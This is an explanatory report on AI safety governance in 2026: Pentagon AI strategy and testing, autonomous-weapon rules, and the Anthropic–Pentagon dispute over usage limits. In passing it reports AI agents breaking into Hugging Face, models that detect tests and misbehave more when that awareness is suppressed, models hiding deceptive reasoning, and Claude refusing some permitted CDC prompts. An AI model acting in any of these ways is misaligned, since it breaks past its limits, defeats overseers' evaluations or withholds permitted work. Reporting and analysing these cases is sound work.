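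The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would exempt most start-ups. They would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A challenger would face the rules only once it was large, which might be just when it began to threaten Anthropic. Even if the rules helped Anthropic, they could still prevent accidents.

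Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Relying on companies' own risk reports is also a problem. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy that it treated as the real one.

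### Commercial rivals or foreign rivals?

Competition among American companies seems to explain more of what AI developers did in 2026 than competition with China does. Anthropic's February policy change made a pause depend on its lead over other developers. OpenAI complains that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk starting one alone. Their worry was reasonable, since Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

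Developers cite China mainly as a reason not to stop completely. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips from China while American companies slow down. But by his figures, a six-week delay would preserve most of the lead over China, though it could let an American rival catch up. Companies also have a political reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat.

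Competition can make companies safer. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices, and he calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits his account. But thezvi suspects some candidates praise safety practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

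A single American project would have no domestic rivals, but that alone would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the people who missed the warnings all worked for the same company.

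## How have governments and militaries handled AI safety so far?

No government is known to run a frontier laboratory, but armed forces write rules for AI weapons and decide when a system is ready to use, and civilian agencies test companies' models. They can fairly be judged by the same standards as a company, which are whether their safety rules hold up when a rival is close and how much outsiders can check. The United States did poorly by these standards in 2025 and 2026. It kept most of its written rules, but it cut the staff who oversee weapons testing and told the armed forces to put speed first.

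### What the rules require of autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves, and weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, and lawyers must check that these weapons comply with the law of war.

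The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed this in 2021, and says he was wrong. The "appropriate" level of judgment the directive requires can be low. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before any sailor could approve it.

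Legal review depends on testing. Lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct a weapon at a military target without hitting everyone nearby. The answer depends partly on how often the weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank, which a lawyer can't work out from the design.

Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. When campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department gave reporters a similar answer that September. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or the Pentagon kept the reviews secret. OpenAI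 and Google disclosed their agents' intrusions late and incompletely, but the public still knows more about those intrusions than about any senior review of an autonomous weapon.

The White House ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. In June, the Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the new version might relax the requirement for human judgment over non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

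### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent the armed forces a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using one several months old gives up a real advantage. If the Pentagon tested and bought a language model as slowly as it buys aircraft, the model would be obsolete before anyone used it. He wants small teams to give new tools to operators, collect their feedback within days and fix what doesn't work.

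This makes good sense for office software, where someone can correct a bad report, but less sense for targeting, where the first mistake may kill people. The strategy covers both. It gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, and one of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

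Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither risk. He may not have meant alignment in the technical sense, because the memorandum doesn't define the word and the Pentagon's AI office defines it as how well models represent human preferences or values. Elsewhere he attacks models with "ideological 'tuning'", so he may have partly meant political bias. Whatever he meant, programme managers will probably read the sentence as permission to accept faults they haven't measured.

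Under the strategy, each leading project must report its deployment speed every month, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. Hegseth doesn't ask for monthly figures on errors or failed tests, so a manager who delays a system for six weeks to investigate a strange result will look worse on paper than one who doesn't.

The Pentagon's AI suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a main criterion for choosing them. If four companies each released a model every two months, the Pentagon would have 24 models a year to assess, or about one every 15 days, and would need to test each with the military software around it. Testers could save time by using the developers' results. The voluntary review may also give the government early access to some models, but its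 classified tests are about hacking and won't show whether a model misreads satellite images.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, and Hegseth names test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers". The board can't waive operational testing of major weapons, which Congress requires by law. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so the board can apparently waive its additional safeguards, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive. The under secretary who sets up the board also receives the monthly reports on speed. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, different people control the schedule and the technical requirements.

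Finally, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The argument for this is the one Dees made, that elected officials rather than suppliers should decide how the country fights. But a supplier may forbid a use because it knows its model isn't reliable enough, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Under the new wording, a supplier can still warn the Pentagon but can't forbid a lawful use. The law of war requires care in choosing targets but sets no error rate for AI models, so the Pentagon has to find each model's limits by testing.

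Other measures favour caution. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. The White House's June memorandum ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a rule that took effect on 8 September and requires programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions. However, the standard testing methods were not due until 3 October, almost nine months after Hegseth told the Pentagon to move faster.

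### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports on the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts authorised posts or actual staff. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or by 76%, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). But some of those posts were apparently empty, since a defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there before the order. On those figures, the whole office shrank by about half. CBS News reported that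 it was overseeing more than 230 weapons systems at the time, so each remaining person had about five to watch instead of two or three.

Hegseth said an internal review had found that the Pentagon's testing office did redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Some of the work may well have duplicated the services' own tests. But Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, warned that the cuts would stop it from doing what Congress requires.

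GAO later found that the staff cuts limit how many weapons the office can oversee and how closely, and that a halt to one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office's staff also worry that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The cuts removed senior civilians whose rank had put the office on a more equal footing with the officers running weapons programmes, and GAO thinks this made the services take the office less seriously. Experience with submarines suggests that the rank of staff may matter as much as their number.

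The cuts weren't aimed at AI in particular. Many of the models the Pentagon buys aren't part of a major weapon, so the office might never have tested them anyway. The cuts matter more for AI built into drones and missiles.

The people who will use those weapons may also take on more of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Operators know how they'll use a drone, so their tests could be more realistic, but they may also be reluctant to fail a weapon they have been waiting for.

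### Known failures and hidden ones

Military software has contributed to deaths on its own side before. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two cases involving the Patriot air-defence system. In 1991 a timing error stopped a battery in Saudi Arabia from intercepting an Iraqi missile, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Newer autonomous systems have also failed in trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had run into it. In a separate trial, a drone boat accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it.

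Trials exist to find such faults, so a failed trial isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. CNAS is more worried about faults that trials miss. Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, but an AI model learns its behaviour from data, and it may learn the wrong aim. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right. Tests on the original course couldn't have revealed the problem, because running right always led to the coin.

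This differs from ordinary unreliability. A more capable model will make fewer of the mistakes that come from a lack of capability, such as confusing lorries with tanks, but if it has learned to pursue the wrong targets, it may find more of them. Its errors can also add up, since they all come from the same mistaken aim.

A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for the previous version. When researchers suppressed the parts of the newer model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. A Pentagon tester could therefore run a model through hundreds of exercises and still learn little about how it would behave in real operations.

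CNAS suspects misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations that training didn't cover, and the enemy will try to create more of them. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas an army may need a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force, but only with authorisation. CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them. These arguments are plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether a military setting changes how models behave.

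It recommends that agencies hold exercises in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, acts as a misaligned model and tries to get past the safeguards. Like Davidson and colleagues, it also recommends buying from more than one developer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. The paper warns that if the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning looked bad, developers might train their models to hide it.

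CNAS accepts the need for urgency but not Hegseth's trade-off. It argues that as models become more capable, the limit on their military use will be whether commanders can trust them. An army that can't rely on its AI will have to keep restricting what the AI can do, so alignment research could help it move faster. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, but less so for a manager who has to decide next month whether to use the model that is already available.

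### Systems that recommend targets

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons, such as decision-support systems that analyse intelligence and suggest targets and ways to attack them. These systems seem less dangerous than a weapon that fires by itself, because a person still authorises each strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that this is a mistake. An analyst with ten hours to check 100 possible targets has six minutes for each. If an AI system produces 1,000 targets in the same time, the analyst has 36 seconds for each. The system also gives the analyst a ranking, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian deaths, and people under time pressure tend to trust such figures. A model might even learn to give low estimates of civilian deaths because its operators prefer them. The analyst still makes the decision but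 has little chance of noticing an error.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover these systems. They would make one named person accountable for each attack in which AI helped choose the target, require lawyers to review the systems as they review weapons, and have the armed forces keep readable records of how the systems produced each recommendation.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. It doesn't release the text, but Bloomberg News obtained it and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon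 official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, and the doctrine anticipates a change.

The 2026 war with Iran is the most important recent case, but there is little public evidence about it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that American forces used decision-support systems in Iran, and that Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of Palantir's Maven system. During the war, a strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, according to Bloomberg News.

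Bloomberg's account leaves open whether AI had any part in the strike, so we can't conclude that AI chose the school. People have made similar mistakes without AI, for example by using old maps. To find out whether AI contributed, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what data it used and how long anyone spent checking.

### What national security practitioners think

People who work in national security are more cautious about AI than Hegseth's strategy is. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the participants, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median participant had ten years' experience there.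 The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It closed the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the answers weren't a reaction to that news.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75% |
| Is the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level you find acceptable? | Yes for 61% of those who answered both parts |
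| Could operators detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and restore control? | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% said it is difficult or impossible |
| Must a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said yes |
| Should there be a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation? | 56% said yes |

The survey doesn't represent the whole national security community. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even with $150 on offer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, supported the work. The wide range of answers about loss of control suggests that many participants were guessing.

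Participants shared some of Hegseth's impatience. When asked what the country's defences against AI threats lacked, 59% chose speed of response, and participants saw slow purchasing as one of the main obstacles to using AI in the armed forces. But the military risk they ranked highest was that AI would make decisions move too fast for human command. They also agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems. These views are consistent if the armed forces should buy and test AI systems faster, but still test them before fielding them.

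### Civilian testing in the United States and Britain

A civilian agency might test AI more openly than an army, but this hasn't gone well in the United States. A small centre in the Commerce Department has the job. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on AI models had stopped.

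Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will suppress or soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but the public would not know whether findings had been suppressed or softened unless the results were published.

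The centre receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers. The British institute publishes many of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. In August 2026 it published a report on a security incident, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list among that summer's cases of AI models breaking out of their limits.

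The British institute shows that a state body can test frontier models and tell the public what it finds. But it mostly relies on companies to give it access before release, and it can't block a model that fails. The institute is good evidence for independent public testing, but not for state development, because it doesn't have to build the models or win a war with them.

Testing AI agents is difficult even for a well-funded agency. Researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step. Commanders who judge a targeting system only by whether it found the target could miss the same kind of mistake.

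### What is known about China

Hegseth argues for speed on the assumption that rivals won't wait, but there is very little public evidence on how carefully China's armed forces test AI. The Chinese government said in a 2021 position paper that people should remain in control of AI weapons. It has published no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, no audits of its military testing and no list of failures.

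Most of the evidence is indirect. Chinese defence experts have written about technical obstacles to using AI in war, and Sam Bresnick collected their views for Georgetown University in 2024. Their articles show that people around the People's Liberation Army (PLA) know about the problems, but not what its testers do about them. Researchers have also studied the PLA's procurement notices, which show what it wants to buy but not how it decides whether a system works.

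China may find realistic testing harder than the United States does, because it last fought a major war in 1979. Hegseth counts two decades of combat data among America's advantages. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde into a proposal for Russia to give China combat data from the war in Ukraine in return for AI technology. Such data could help Chinese engineers test their systems as well as build them.

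None of this shows whether China is more or less careful than the United States. The lack of reported accidents isn't reassuring, since the Soviet navy didn't report its reactor accidents at the time.

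## What happened when a company and the Pentagon disagreed about limits?

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to an open dispute with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on how the armed forces used its Claude AI models. The government responded by barring the company from military work, and Anthropic won in one court and lost in another.

The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points, but neither side disputed most of the facts she sets out.

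### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

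In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from December to March.

A military operation made the talks harder. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the partisan conservative site RedState, says press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection, and Michael did not name anything Anthropic had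 done to stop it.

### The deadline and the threats

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

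Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

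Lin thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are less contradictory than they sound, because a supplier is most dangerous to an army that needs it but can't rely on it. The government's later behaviour is harder to explain. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. But on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said the NSA had begun deploying it.

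### The Pentagon's case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use of AI is making military policy. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company".

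Limits can also endanger an operation, even if the company means well. It isn't always clear where defending a base against a swarm of drones becomes autonomous warfare, and an officer might have seconds to decide. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see such a call as asking a vendor for permission to fire.

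The Pentagon also worried that Claude itself might refuse orders, because Anthropic trains it to turn down some requests. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later resolved the problem. But a refusal during a battle could get people killed before anyone fixed it.

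These are good reasons to buy a different model, but they don't show that Anthropic had the "veto power" over operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking. Once a Claude model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or read the prompts. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might hide unwanted behaviour in a later version.

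Government lawyers told Lin in July that the Pentagon's ability to evaluate AI models is limited because they are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Fortune (2026). That may well be true, but it isn't a reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A government laboratory would have the same difficulty evaluating a model that one of its own staff had tampered with.

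### Anthropic's case for the limits

Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was partly about its product's reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A company that knows its product is unreliable for a particular use has good reason to rule that use out, even if it's legal.

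Surveillance is a danger partly because Claude might be too good at it. Agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers, but they have too few analysts to turn it into a profile of every American. An AI model could do much of that work. Anthropic argued that existing law "was not written to address" this, so a promise to stay within the law would permit things Congress had never considered. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

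Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the department. But the Pentagon could reply that if the law already forbids these uses, the contract only adds a company's right to define the terms. The disagreement is over uses that the law allows but Anthropic would call mass surveillance or autonomous warfare.

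The reliability argument will stop applying once models become reliable enough. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so officials could fairly wonder whether the company would have agreed to drop them even if Claude had passed every test.

### Two laws and two results

The government had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Anthropic also used that case to challenge Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The Washington, D.C., case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers manipulation by "any person".

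| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Temporarily blocked the public orders and the "adversary" designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the FASCSA designation |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled the public orders and the "adversary" designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |

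In August Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that it had given the company no chance to respond. She thought the "adversary" law applied to covert sabotage, not to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had done it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier at any time.

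The judges in Washington gave more weight to the war with Iran. In April they compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, according to an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude to stop it from doing national security work. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but said FASCSA depends on what a supplier does, not why.

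Katsas could distinguish Lin's reading of the "adversary" law because FASCSA is worded differently. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, notes that the D.C. judges thought Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy played no part. Lin's view fits better with Hegseth's announcement, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

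*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by another law firm, Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved unclear points in the government's favour. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like the other law, requires malicious intent.

The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.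 If that happens, a company that wants military contracts will have a reason to leave out some refusals when training its models, including some that prevent misuse.

Many defence veterans took Anthropic's side. Former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta backed the company in outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The only outside brief for the Pentagon came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Someone can oppose the punishment and still think Anthropic was wrong about the contract, so the briefs don't show that the veterans wanted companies to set limits on war. As the law blog Notice & Comment points out, the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

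### The position at the end of 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

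The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from Trump's wider order.

Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for "war activities". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his CNBC interview, he complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint doesn't match the court record, in which only the two limits were still in dispute. RedState also says that Anthropic allowed Claude's use in weapons development.

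### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said at the time that the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. By his account, OpenAI had won limits very similar to the ones Anthropic lost its contract over.

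The difference may be in who can set limits beyond existing law. A clause that restates current law and policy doesn't restrict the lawful kinds of surveillance that worried Anthropic, and the government can change its policy. "Human responsibility" is also a weaker requirement than human approval, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, and Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons.

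OpenAI also said it had agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published. He may have been right, but he also had a reason to criticize the deal, since his company had just lost the work to OpenAI.

Less is known about the other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised the same concerns, though he was negotiating when he said it. The "any lawful use" rule applies to them too. Some employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

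### Could a government laboratory have refused?

If the head of a Pentagon laboratory rejected a lawful use, they would probably be ordered to allow it and then replaced. Staff could resign or complain to Congress, but the public might never hear about the dispute. Anthropic, as a private company, could publish its reasons and sue. The government then had to defend its decision in open court, and it put the entire official record of that decision on the public docket.

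Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction prevented some of the damage. Investors still valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November, but a smaller developer might have given in before the first hearing.

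The government therefore had a lot of power over a company it didn't own. It could end contracts, push Anthropic out of other companies' military work and threaten to force it to cooperate. But it couldn't replace Claude immediately. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

Davidson and colleagues recommend having several suppliers, but this made Anthropic's refusal less effective. When several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal may only change who gets the contract. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or force a company to supply one.

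The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with a model that Anthropic had already trained, so it doesn't show whether a company or a state would build AI more safely. Neither limit would make Claude's weights harder to steal or its agents easier to contain. Limits like these also don't have to come from a company, because Congress could write both into law, and they would then bind the armed forces no matter who built the model.

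## Does competition make developers cut safety?

Competition between suppliers made Anthropic's refusal less effective. It could weaken caution during development in the same way, if a developer that stops to fix a problem just loses the lead to one that doesn't. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races since at least 2013. Hostility between the racers raises the danger in all the main models that include it. The models differ on whether a large lead makes a race safer, which matters because supporters of a national project expect it to have a large lead.

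### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level alone then determines the risk of disaster. If the winner chose 0.8, there is an 80% chance that the AI works and a 20% chance of a disaster.

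Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the reasoning goes like this:

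1. Suppose the leading team chooses safety *s*. If the trailing team lets it win, the trailing team can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*) × *s*.
2. If the trailing team wins with safety *t*, it can expect *t*. It will therefore cut its safety as far as (1 − *e*) × *s* in order to win, but no further, because below that it would do better by losing.
3. At that point its safety is *e* × *s* lower than the leader's, so it has gained *e* × *s* on the leader's score.
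4. If the lead is at least that big, cutting safety doesn't pay. The leader can therefore afford *s* = lead / *e*, or complete safety if the answer is more than 1.

The leader has no reason to cut safety more than it must to win, since further cuts make a disaster more likely and winning by a wider margin brings it no benefit.

The lead is measured in the same units as safety, so a team with a lead of 0.30 could choose a safety level 0.30 higher than its rival's and still tie. If complete safety would delay a team by two years, a lead of 0.30 would be about seven months, and a lead of 0.05 about five weeks.

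### What would a national project change?

Suppose the leading American firm is 0.05 ahead of its nearest American rival, whose enmity is 0.3, and 0.30 ahead of its nearest foreign rival, whose enmity is 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the table covers two competitors at a time.

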